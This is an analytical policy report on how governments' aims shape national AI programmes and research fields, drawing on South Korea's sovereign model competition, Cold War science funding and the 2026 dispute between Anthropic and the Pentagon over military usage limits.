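In South Korea's competition to build a national AI model, the government judges teams on their likely effect on industry and their plans for global growth as well as their technology, according to The Korea Times (2025). The first five teams won their places partly through what an Asia Business Daily headline calls *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*. The first round of tests covered mathematics, reasoning and long texts as well as reliability and safety, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026).

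The eliminations reveal more about what the government wants than the criteria do. The science ministry dropped Naver under a rule that a model's open-source components must not expose it to outside control, as Digital Today reported. In the second round, in August, Motif Technologies had the best results on the global benchmarks. SK Telecom led on the Korean benchmarks and among professional users, while LG AI Research did best with experts and ordinary citizens, according to Money Today (2026). The ministry dropped Motif and kept SK Telecom, LG and a third company, Upstage. A sponsor that wanted only the most capable model would probably have kept Motif.

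An industry ministry does not need to be first either. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote in September that many industries could do without a massive frontier model and needed AI suited to their own field, for reasons of cost, speed, security and specialisation (quoted in Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, make a more general argument, taken from the scholar Jeffrey Ding, that a country's technological power depends primarily on how widely its people and businesses use a technology. On this view, a country that gets a model a year late could still gain more from it than the inventor if its factories and hospitals put it to better use. China's AI Plus targets, which are for numbers of users rather than breakthroughs,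 fit this reasoning.

Wide adoption also depends on trust. Chessen, a former US diplomat, and Martell, a former chief AI officer at the Pentagon, point to nuclear power, which by their count has caused 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but lost the public's confidence anyway. An industry ministry that wants people to use AI therefore has a selfish reason to prevent accidents. But it may also favour a domestic product over a better foreign one and leave its users worse off, as China's government apparently did when it steered DeepSeek towards Huawei chips.

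### Prestige

A government that seeks prestige wants to impress foreign leaders, foreign publics and its own voters, who respond to dramatic firsts and simple rankings. Economists call a luxury a Veblen good, after Thorstein Veblen, if people want it more when it costs more. The high price is part of the attraction because it keeps others out. Lilach Gilady's *The Price of Prestige* applies this idea to state spending on space programmes, costly weapons and even foreign aid.

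In 1990 the largest contributors to United Nations peacekeeping were Canada, Finland and Austria. By 2018 they were Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Rwanda, as Jessica Trisko Darden notes in a review of Gilady's book for the Independent Institute. Gilady argues that this happened because peacekeeping became too cheap to set a middle power apart. National AI models may lose their prestige in the same way. A country gets little credit for training one if a university can do it too, so a government that wants prestige will look for something only a few can afford, such as a frontier model or an enormous computing centre.

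Price alone can't explain why a government buys one expensive symbol rather than another, and Darden complains that Gilady says little about why only some states seek prestige this way. Paul Musgrave and Daniel Nexon offer a partial answer in their work on the Apollo Moon programme and the treasure fleets that China's Ming dynasty sent across the Indian Ocean. They argue that leaders spend heavily on symbols when their standing is in doubt, and choose whatever contest their audience already treats as proof of leadership. They accept that this contest may be hard to predict.

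In April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. In US government polling reported that October, 78 per cent of Britons thought the Soviet Union was ahead in space, and 7 per cent thought the United States was. President Kennedy asked about cheaper ways to show American superiority, including a space laboratory and a robotic landing, but NASA advised that only a crewed Moon landing was sure to beat the Soviets. Apollo cost about $98 billion in 2008 prices, more than four times as much as the Manhattan Project. In private, Kennedy told NASA's administrator that he was "not that interested in space". He also complained that nobody knew anything about a world-leading particle accelerator at Stanford that was costing $125 million. Apollo's last Moon landing came in 1972, three years after its first.

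A government that backed AI for similar reasons would favour a record-breaking model over better maintenance or obscure science, and might lose interest after winning. It could also settle for being one of the leading countries. South Korea's government wants the country to be one of the world's top three AI powers, according to Asia Business Daily. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) reports that more than 60 countries have a national AI strategy, partly because governments increasingly link AI to their global standing.

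But restraint can also bring prestige. Sagan contrasts France in the 1950s, whose leaders saw the bomb as a way to remain a great power, with Ukraine in the 1990s, which gave up more than 4,000 nuclear weapons left over from the Soviet Union. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came between the two decisions, and by the 1990s a new nuclear state would have been grouped with North Korea and Iraq. American aid and economic pressure also strongly influenced Ukraine's choice. Frontier AI has no equivalent treaty, so for now a government would get little credit abroad for holding a model back.

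### Different parts of a state want different things

Officials in the same government can want different things, so treating each government as a single actor, as this section has so far, can mislead. India's nuclear programme is an example. China tested a bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a war, yet India did not start a crash programme. Its prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, opposed building weapons, partly because of estimates that they would cost $42 million to $84 million. Homi Bhabha, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, said that 50 bombs would cost less than $21 million, a figure that left out the reactors. Bhabha's successor then stopped the preparatory work.

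Scientists who favoured a bomb later won over Indira Gandhi, who approved a test in May 1974. The defence minister learned of the final decision ten days before the test, and nobody asked the armed forces how the weapon would fit into their war plans. Gandhi was deeply unpopular, but in a poll the following month, 90 per cent of those who had heard of the test said they were proud of it, and her support rose by a third. Sagan concedes that there is no firm evidence of her reasons, but these details suggest that ambitious scientists and a struggling politician did a good deal to drive a project that looked military from abroad.

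AI programmes have similar divisions. The leaders of Trump's Super Intelligence Force come from agencies whose duties give them different reasons to care about AI. In South Korea, the science ministry has to serve industry while also delivering the top-three ranking. Legislators often want someone to hold responsible. When the ministry said that progress abroad had overtaken its plan, Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of the National Assembly, replied that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the project began, and that South Korea lacked a strategy.

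### One model, four sponsors

Suppose a laboratory in a medium-sized country has just trained a general-purpose model. The model is slightly weaker than the best foreign ones, but it is excellent in the national language and unusually good at finding flaws in software. The table shows what four sponsors might do with it.

| Sponsor | Release date | Openness | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | April, a month before a competitor's launch | Paid access, with the parameters kept secret | Faults that would lose customers or bring lawsuits |
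| Defence ministry | March for its cyber specialists; combat units after a year of trials; never for the public | Classified | Performance under jamming and deception |
| Industry ministry | September, when local businesses have the tools and training to use it | Free to download and use commercially | Cost, accuracy in the national language, and foreign components |
| Head of government | June, on the eve of an international summit | A public demonstration, with downloads if they bring more credit | International rankings, and anything that could go wrong on stage |

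The sharpest disagreement would be over whether to release the model openly. The industry ministry wants it released so that local firms can adapt it. For a similar reason, South Korea's competing teams proposed licences that permit commercial use. The defence ministry would object because a hostile intelligence service could download the model and use it to find flaws in the country's software. The company would also object, because it could no longer charge for access. The head of government would have to decide, perhaps with the summit in mind.

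Each sponsor also tests for the failures it expects to be blamed for. All four could miss a fault that appeared only after months of use and mainly harmed people in other countries.

Suppose a hostile neighbour announces a stronger model for May. The defence ministry shortens its trials, and the industry ministry moves money from training for businesses to buying chips. The head of government wants a launch in April, and the company, which had planned one anyway, asks for subsidies and lighter rules in the name of national security. The four sponsors now make nearly the same choice, although their aims still differ.

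### Do more sponsors lead to more kinds of AI?

A field with more kinds of sponsor may pursue more kinds of goal. Chessen and Martell argue that private investment leans heavily towards generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, and that public money should go to other technical approaches that might turn out better. They also want the state to fund safety research and shared records of how experts solve problems. Companies tend to spend too little on public goods like these because they can't easily keep the benefits for themselves. Switzerland's open Apertus model is an existing example of a public good in AI. Companies do some work outside the main markets, though. *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026) describes start-ups and large companies that are building models for languages other than English and Mandarin.

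Aguirre thinks the motives are converging instead. He says that states talk publicly about economic and scientific leadership but privately see AGI as a military revolution comparable to nuclear weapons, and that both companies and countries believe intelligence is power and that they would be its best stewards. Claims about private beliefs are hard to check. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, writing for Perry World House, relies more on behaviour. He argues that fierce rivalry gives both companies and countries a reason to cut corners on safety and security, and that companies already do.

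The evidence from nuclear history is mixed. Sagan notes that West Germany, Italy, Sweden and several other European states faced much the same Soviet threat as France and could have built a bomb, but did not. A later reply, *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, accepts that domestic politics and norms matter but concludes from several cases that security concerns shape both. If so, a programme started for industrial growth or prestige could become a security programme once officials were frightened enough.

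*Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reports that fear of losing access to foreign models sped up the government's effort to control the AI that defends its critical infrastructure. The science ministry then planned a separate frontier programme, to begin in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), nearly nine times the roughly 530 billion won for the existing project. Officials changed their view of the competition after Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). Bae said the new programme would respond to cyber threats and tackle problems that humanity had been unable to solve, and warned of a widening gap between countries with frontier AI and those without it.

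The convergence is only partial. South Korea is mostly trying to avoid dependence on an ally rather than defeat an enemy, and Bae insists that the older project will continue because industry still needs cheaper, specialised models. But most of the new money is going to frontier models, where South Korea will be pursuing much the same kind of system as the American and Chinese companies. The older project may also struggle to keep a separate purpose, because Lee Seong-yeob, a professor of technology management at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to use the frontier programme's model instead if that programme succeeds.

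## Does government money change what a research field works on?

A sponsor's aims affect a field only if they reach the people who do the work. South Korea's science ministry can drop a team from its competition, but most sponsors have less control over researchers, and scientists are good at describing what they already wanted to study in terms a funder likes. Historians and economists have examined several fields in which a state became the main sponsor or an important customer. Their evidence suggests that government money often changes which questions a field studies and who may see the answers, but has less effect on the answers themselves.

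### American physics and the military

The longest-running argument is about physics in the United States between 1940 and 1960. The historian Paul Forman started it with *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987). The things he tracked included membership of the American Physical Society, papers at its meetings, journal articles and, above all, budgets (Kaiser, 2020). Funding for basic physics research, which isn't meant to produce a particular device, grew 25-fold in the 15 years from the eve of the Second World War. In 1949, 96 per cent of it came from defence agencies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, a nominally civilian body that ran the nuclear weapons complex. Congress created a civilian alternative, the National Science Foundation, in 1950, but by 1954 the defence share had risen to 98 per cent.

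Forman then studied quantum electronics, the field that produced atomic clocks, lasers and masers, the microwave forerunners of lasers. He argued that military sponsors had turned physics towards techniques and devices they could use, and that physicists had taken on their sponsors' interests while believing themselves independent. The maser fits his account well. Charles Townes, who chaired a Navy advisory committee on very short radio waves, thought of it in Washington in 1951, on the morning of a committee meeting.

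Forman's figures show that physicists depended on the military, but not that the military steered their research, since a sponsor can fund 98 per cent of a field without choosing what it studies. Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics* (1990), accepted that defence agencies were the main patrons of American civilian science from 1945 to 1957, but argued that physics flourished under them and became more varied. High-energy particle physics grew alongside the highly militarily useful field of microelectronics, despite having little military use itself. Kevles also objected to the idea that military money had distorted physics, because it assumes that physics had a natural course to begin with.

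Both historians could be right about the same facts. Imagine a field of 100 researchers, 70 of whom work on questions of no military interest. A defence ministry then expands the field to 1,000 researchers, 300 of whom work on such questions. Kevles could point out that the number of people working on these questions has more than quadrupled, and Forman could point out that their share of the field has fallen from 70 per cent to 30 per cent. Which matters more depends on what else the extra 900 people could have done with their careers.

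Gravity research is the best example of a field that a military sponsor funded without steering. The US Air Force supported it from 1956, according to *A Golden Age of General Relativity?* (2016), although nobody expected a weapon from Einstein's theory. Robert Dicke's group at Princeton often started new lines of research and told its military funders afterwards. *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016) suggests that the funders tolerated this because the work was cheap and harmless, might turn out to be useful, and kept the armed forces in touch with people whose advice they might one day need. One physicist remembered the military as "absolutely the most wonderful way to get money". But the funding depended on political support, and the Air Force's support for gravitation ended in 1969 with the Mansfield Amendment, in which Congress barred the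 Pentagon from paying for research without a direct link to a military function.

Even a sponsor that doesn't try to steer a field changes it by changing its size. Kaiser described how, after the war, the number of new physics doctorates in the United States grew twice as fast as the number in all other fields combined. After the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the number of departments offering them doubled between 1958 and 1960. When the boom ended, physics also shrank faster than any other field. Kaiser has argued that crowded classrooms affected the content of physics too. Lecturers with very large classes set more calculations and spent less time on what quantum mechanics means, although military leaders hadn't asked for this change.

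The effect varied. *Philosophy Enters the Optics Laboratory* relates the historian Joan Bromberg's finding that researchers in quantum optics, a field useful for weapons, worked on devices and the foundations of quantum mechanics side by side, and that each kind of work suggested problems for the other. Heyck and Kaiser (2010) reviewed a generation of such studies in *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War* and concluded that the source and scale of the money did not determine the results. Researchers on one military-funded project, for example, interviewed Soviet refugees and found the Soviet system more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe.

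### The ocean as the Navy needed to know it

Oceanography gives clearer evidence of steering, because the US Navy dominated this small field for decades and had a specific need, to hide its own submarines and find Soviet ones. In *Science on a Mission*, Oreskes (2020) concludes that the Navy's involvement affected the content of the science, based on detailed case studies of institutions such as Scripps in California and Woods Hole in Massachusetts.

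Some of the effects were good for science. Sonar operators had trouble with the thermocline, the layer in which seawater quickly gets colder with depth, because it bends sound. The Navy paid oceanographers to study it, which led to an influential theory of how deep water circulates around the globe. In their review of *Science on a Mission*, Watkins and Ohnesorge write that the Navy had drawn attention to a part of the ocean that almost everyone else had ignored. The Navy also paid for Alvin, a small submarine intended for underwater warfare and rescue. Scientists later used it for basic research, and deep-sea work of this kind led to the discovery of hydrothermal vents, which are hot springs on the sea floor.

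Navy funding did much less for marine biology. In 1965 the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed using the submersible Alvin to look for giant squid, but sea life was not a priority for the Navy, according to Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*. This neglect caused a problem later, when oceanographers wanted to measure ocean warming by sending sound through the water. The public and politicians first wanted to know whether the noise would harm whales and other marine mammals, but hardly anyone had studied the question. The Navy, whose own equipment made a lot of noise underwater, had no reason to fund that research.

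Oreskes argues that Navy secrecy also delayed the acceptance of plate tectonics, the theory that the continents move. The Navy classified much of the data on the shape of the sea floor, so geologists without a clearance could not examine some of the best evidence for the theory. Some oceanographers got around the rules by publishing blurred maps, which showed the general pattern without the details.

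Oreskes's method is limited because there was no separate, civilian-funded American oceanography to compare with the Navy-funded field, and without the Navy there might have been far less oceanography of any kind. Briscoe, reviewing the book for *Oceanography*, took its thesis to be that a funder's money probably taints research and makes the results hard to trust. The case studies support a narrower claim, since the thermocline work was sound and most of the harm came from questions that researchers didn't ask.

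Oreskes found that oceanographers who had worked on military problems later described their work as pure science. This was more common than what people in the field joked about, which was "painting their projects blue", or pretending to care about the Navy's problems to get its money. The oceanographers may have persuaded themselves, wanted to seem trustworthy, or shared the Navy's anti-communism and so never felt its influence as pressure. Her finding weakens the evidence from the surveys of AGI projects, in which the stated goals of eight of the nine projects with military connections were purely intellectual, because the oceanographers might have described their own goals the same way.

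### Police contracts and facial recognition in China

China's facial recognition industry offers a better test than the history of physics or oceanography, because it has many firms to compare, which received different kinds of government contract at different times, while historians of those fields have only one history to study. For *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman collected data on the firms and their contracts with public security agencies, chiefly the police. Facial recognition systems learn from images of faces, and the police have far more of these than any private firm. A firm that trains an algorithm on police video may be able to reuse what it learns in a product for banks or shops.

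Simply comparing firms that won contracts with firms that did not would be misleading, because the better firms would probably win more contracts and write more software anyway. The economists therefore used a method called triple differences, which combines three comparisons:

- They compared each firm's software output before and after it received a contract.
- They compared contracts in places where the police could collect a lot of surveillance video with contracts in places where they could collect little.
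- They compared public security contracts with other government contracts in the same places, to remove any general advantage of working for a rich or well-equipped local government.

Firms with data-rich government contracts later developed substantially more commercial AI software than firms with data-poor ones. Because both groups had a government client, the difference should come from access to the data rather than from the client's money or prestige. *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2021), a version of the study, reported that the firms with data-rich contracts also produced more software for governments. Bombardini (2021), in *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, called the study and a companion paper the first to show that government purchases of AI have important spillovers for commercial AI.

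The companion paper, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), examines why local governments bought facial recognition. Its data cover 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest in their area. The purchases seem to have reduced protest. Good weather normally brings more people out to protest, but this effect was weaker in places that had bought more facial recognition. The firms that won the contracts then innovated more for both government and commercial customers. They released about 49 per cent more software products in the two years after a contract than before it, according to MIT News. Some of that increase might have happened anyway in a booming industry, so the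 comparison between data-rich and data-poor contracts is better evidence of cause.

These studies have weaknesses too. The economists could not see which video each firm used, so they inferred it from the police's capacity to record. They counted software products, so a minor update counted as much as a breakthrough. They also studied an industry in which the state holds an unusually large share of the useful data, so the effect is probably smaller where the state holds less.

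A government can therefore steer an industry toward its own needs without shrinking the commercial side, but this could still do harm. The 2021 version includes a theoretical model in which a surveillance state's demand for AI may incidentally promote growth but also distort innovation, use up resources that other work needs and infringe civil liberties. The engineers improving face-matching for the police, and then for shops, were not working on medical imaging or translation. As with the Navy and marine biology, it is very hard to count the research that did not happen.

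### Does public research replace private research?

If a government pays for research that companies would have done anyway, or hires the people they needed, the total amount of research may hardly change. Economists call this crowding out. The opposite, crowding in, happens when public research makes private research more worthwhile, for example by paying for an expensive laboratory that a company can use for its own projects.

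In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, first published in 2019, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied how government research funding affects companies' own research spending. They used data on industries in the rich countries of the OECD and on individual French firms. Governments may favour industries that are already doing well, which would make public money look more effective than it is, so the economists focused on changes in defence research spending. When a country increases this spending after an attack or a change in the international situation, industries with traditionally close ties to the military, such as aerospace, receive much more of the extra money than others do. These increases have little to do with the industries' commercial prospects. In both sets of data, companies spent more on their own research when government funding rose, an effect called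 crowding in. When government-funded research rose by 10 per cent, company-funded research rose by about 5 per cent. Productivity also rose.

The result depends on the assumption that a military build-up affects an industry only through research. But a government that pays for more research on fighter aircraft usually buys more of them too, and companies may invest because they expect those orders. Higher spending can also buy less research than it appears to. In an earlier study of the United States, the economist Austan Goolsbee found that a good part of government research money went to higher pay for existing scientists and engineers. This matters for AI because skilled researchers and advanced chips are scarce.

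Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley studied the economic effects of the space race in *Moonshot: Public R&D and Growth*. NASA might have placed its contracts in places that were about to grow anyway, so they used declassified CIA assessments of Soviet space technology to find American counties whose inventors had been patenting similar technology before the race began. These counties received space money because of what the Soviet Union was doing, not because of their own economic outlook. Manufacturing output, employment and investment in space-related industries grew more there, but the gains were about the size one would expect from other kinds of government spending, without the exceptional return that supporters of "moonshots" often promise.

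Neither study measures what the additional research is about. An industry could do 5 per cent more private research and devote the whole increase to missiles. The findings are good news for a government that wants a larger AI industry, but they offer little reassurance about what that industry will build.

### The bomb project after the German threat had gone

A government programme may also continue after the reason for starting it has disappeared. Leading American scientists supported the atomic bomb project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. They had good reason to fear this, since Germany had many of the world's best physicists and controlled rich uranium mines and the only plant that made heavy water, an important material for reactor research (Kevles, 1993, *Heisenberg's Uncertainties*).

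In November 1944 an American intelligence mission, Alsos, found papers in Strasbourg indicating that Germany was nowhere near having an atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, heard late that year that the Germans had given up. He had joined only to deter Hitler, so he asked to leave and was gone by Christmas. He is usually described as the only scientist to quit the project for reasons of conscience. The others kept working, barely slowed by Germany's surrender in May 1945, and tested the first bomb in July.

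In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat wrote that the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying was scientific curiosity, since they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, or feared that leaving would hurt their careers. He judged that most weren't troubled by moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use the bomb. He also recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, say at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. If that was its purpose, the scientists and their sponsor had somewhat different goals from the start.

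Bowler and Morus (2020), in *Science and War*, date the discovery that fears of a German bomb were unfounded to after the war, and the Strasbourg papers reached few people at the time. The United States was also still fighting Japan, and as early as May 1943 the committee overseeing the project had discussed dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet. The German threat may therefore never have been the government's only motive, and its end in 1944 mainly removed the scientists' reason for taking part.

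The Manhattan Project shows that a large state programme can continue with nearly all its staff after their reason for joining has gone, but not how often this happens. People remember it because of what followed, and other programmes ended when their purpose did. The Apollo landings, for example, ended soon after the United States had beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon. Companies also persist with projects because they have already spent so much on them. The case suggests a question for anyone who proposes a crash programme in AI because a rival has one: what would happen to the programme if the rival turned out not to have one?

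### How much of this applies to frontier AI?

The dependence on military funding that Forman documented in physics, and Oreskes in oceanography, hardly exists at the leading AI companies. An American physicist who disliked defence money in 1954 had almost no other source of funding, whereas frontier AI developers have investors and millions of paying customers. A Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million is small next to what the largest technology companies spend on data centres. Dependence is more plausible in universities and national laboratories, which can't afford large amounts of computing power. The Genesis Mission will give their researchers supercomputers along with a government list of scientific challenges, and a scientist whose question is not on the list may struggle to get time on the machines.

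The Chinese studies are closer to the present situation because they are about a government that buys. But the main mechanism in those studies was access to data, and developers of general-purpose models got most of their data from the internet and their own users. Governments still have some data that these companies can't get elsewhere, such as results from nuclear and biological laboratories, records of cyberattacks and reports from soldiers who have used a system in combat. If a company could train on this data and apply what it learned to its commercial models, a fairly small contract might influence its research a good deal. Secrecy rules would often prevent that, and could lead to separate classified models whose improvements would stay inside the government.

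Whoever controls access to research can redirect it without funding it. According to Hecht's *The First Time the Laser Was Classified*, in 1959 the Pentagon classified a million-dollar project to build the first laser after an argument with Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory, and this delayed both sides. Gordon Gould, whose ideas the project was meant to develop, could not get a security clearance to work on it. Theodore Maiman, a physicist at the defence contractor Hughes who worked outside the classified project, built the first working laser in 1960.

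The American order of June 2026 could have a similar influence on AI research, although it restricts access rather than publication. It singles out models only for their skill at cyberattacks, so a developer that wants a quick release has a reason to study and limit its models' hacking ability, but gains nothing under the order from studying other dangers. This would resemble the Navy's effect on oceanography, where researchers did good work on the thermocline but neglected marine life. This is still a prediction, because nobody has yet compared what the leading companies worked on before and after the order, and they keep much of their research private.

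Governments can also influence companies' goals through ideas. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (Deranty and Corbin, 2022) argues that commercial and national competition in AI are directly tied, because states see economic success as part of their rivalry and military strength as protecting their prosperity. A company's leaders may come to share that view without any grant or contract, much as some oceanographers shared the Navy's view of communism. If they do, the amount of public money in AI will be a poor measure of how far governments have changed the field's goals.

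## What happens when a government's aims conflict with a developer's own limits?

AI companies publish rules on what customers may do with their models. Developers set these rules knowing they may lose sales, so changes to them are useful evidence of changing aims. Google adopted limits on military work in 2018 and dropped them in 2025, and OpenAI dropped most of its own in 2024. Neither company was under a legal order to do so. In 2026 Anthropic refused to give up its last two limits, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk.

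### How the companies' rules changed

In 2017 the Pentagon launched Project Maven to develop software that detects and classifies objects in images, and it gave Google an 18-month contract for part of the work. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter to the chief executive opposing any involvement in "the business of war", and several resigned, according to *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020). Google announced in 2018 that it would not renew the contract. It then published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, but promised to keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

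The later changes went the other way:

| Change | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2018 | No published rule on weapons | No weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury"; no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" uses | No using the service to "develop or use weapons"; no general ban on military use |
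| Google, February 2025 | The 2018 pledges on weapons and surveillance | "Appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |
| Anthropic, winter of 2025–26 (its offer to the Pentagon) | A longer list of limits for military users | Two limits, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans |

OpenAI's new wording allows a contract to plan an army's fuel deliveries, which the old wording ruled out. The company explained that some national security work fitted its mission, such as its work with DARPA on cybersecurity tools. When Google dropped its pledges, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote of a global competition for AI leadership and argued that "democracies should lead in AI development". Governments give much the same reason for their own AI programmes.

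Both companies had changed their rules by July 2025, when they won Pentagon contracts alongside Anthropic and xAI. They may have wanted the business, feared losing it to each other, or changed their minds about the military after Russia invaded Ukraine. The timing isn't enough to tell which of these reasons applied, but it shows that a government may be able to get looser rules without threatening anyone.

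### The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sent senior commanders an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He called military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and concluded that "speed wins". Officials were to measure how quickly each of seven flagship projects put AI into use. The newest commercial models should reach the forces within 30 days of their public release, and a supplier's ability to meet that deadline would be a primary criterion in future purchases. Hegseth also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not written into law. His list of possible barriers includes "test and evaluation and certification", which is normally how a military buyer finds out whether a system works.

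Hegseth mentioned the alignment problem at most once, when he told officials to treat the danger of moving too slowly as greater than "the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment". An AI researcher would take the sentence to mean fielding systems that may not do what their operators intend, but it appears in a passage about deployment speed, and he could have meant imperfect agreement among the department's own offices. He ordered measurements of speed, usage, effect on missions and "model objectivity", but not of whether a system does what its operators intend.

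Hegseth was much clearer about permitted uses. The department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and officials had 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The same passage rules out models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful. Defense One (2026) listed "responsible AI" among the barriers Hegseth wanted to remove. He addressed it separately, under a heading about reducing "utopian idealism", but it had the same effect on a company with its own usage rules as the contract language did.

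Pentagon leaders therefore gave little support to military caution, which could in principle slow a race. Hegseth also told officials to buy systems with parts they could replace quickly, which reduces the Pentagon's dependence on any one supplier.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic had worked closely with the military before the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and the company held a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its rules for military users already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude for GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff, and told Anthropic to remove all remaining restrictions. Anthropic agreed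 to remove most of them but wanted to keep contractual assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged draft contract language for three months. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, Hegseth would either label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence.

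The company refused on 26 February. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. DW reported that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the same day that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. The two sides thus claimed to agree about both uses but disagreed about whether a supplier could write the limits into a contract.

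Shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon that day. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei called the safety measures in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He later apologised for the tone.

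The formal notice, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei argued that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts (*Where things stand with the Department of War*, 2026). Talks had not entirely stopped. On the morning of 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model, although Trump had told all agencies to stop working with the company.

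### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The first law, from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The second, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may manipulate a product to deny its function.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim and set aside the designation under the older law. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. In it he warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the company had shown that it could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government had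 no evidence otherwise. Government lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She added that the Pentagon could choose a different supplier.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the 2018 law by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions. He reasoned that although Anthropic could not reach into installed models, it shaped Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version,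 and the Pentagon could not keep using an old one indefinitely. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law but disagreed with her about the government's motive, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law was aimed at deception and subversion, not at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

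On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its lawyers argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, and Lin's decision against the wider campaign also stands.

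### Who should decide how an army uses AI?

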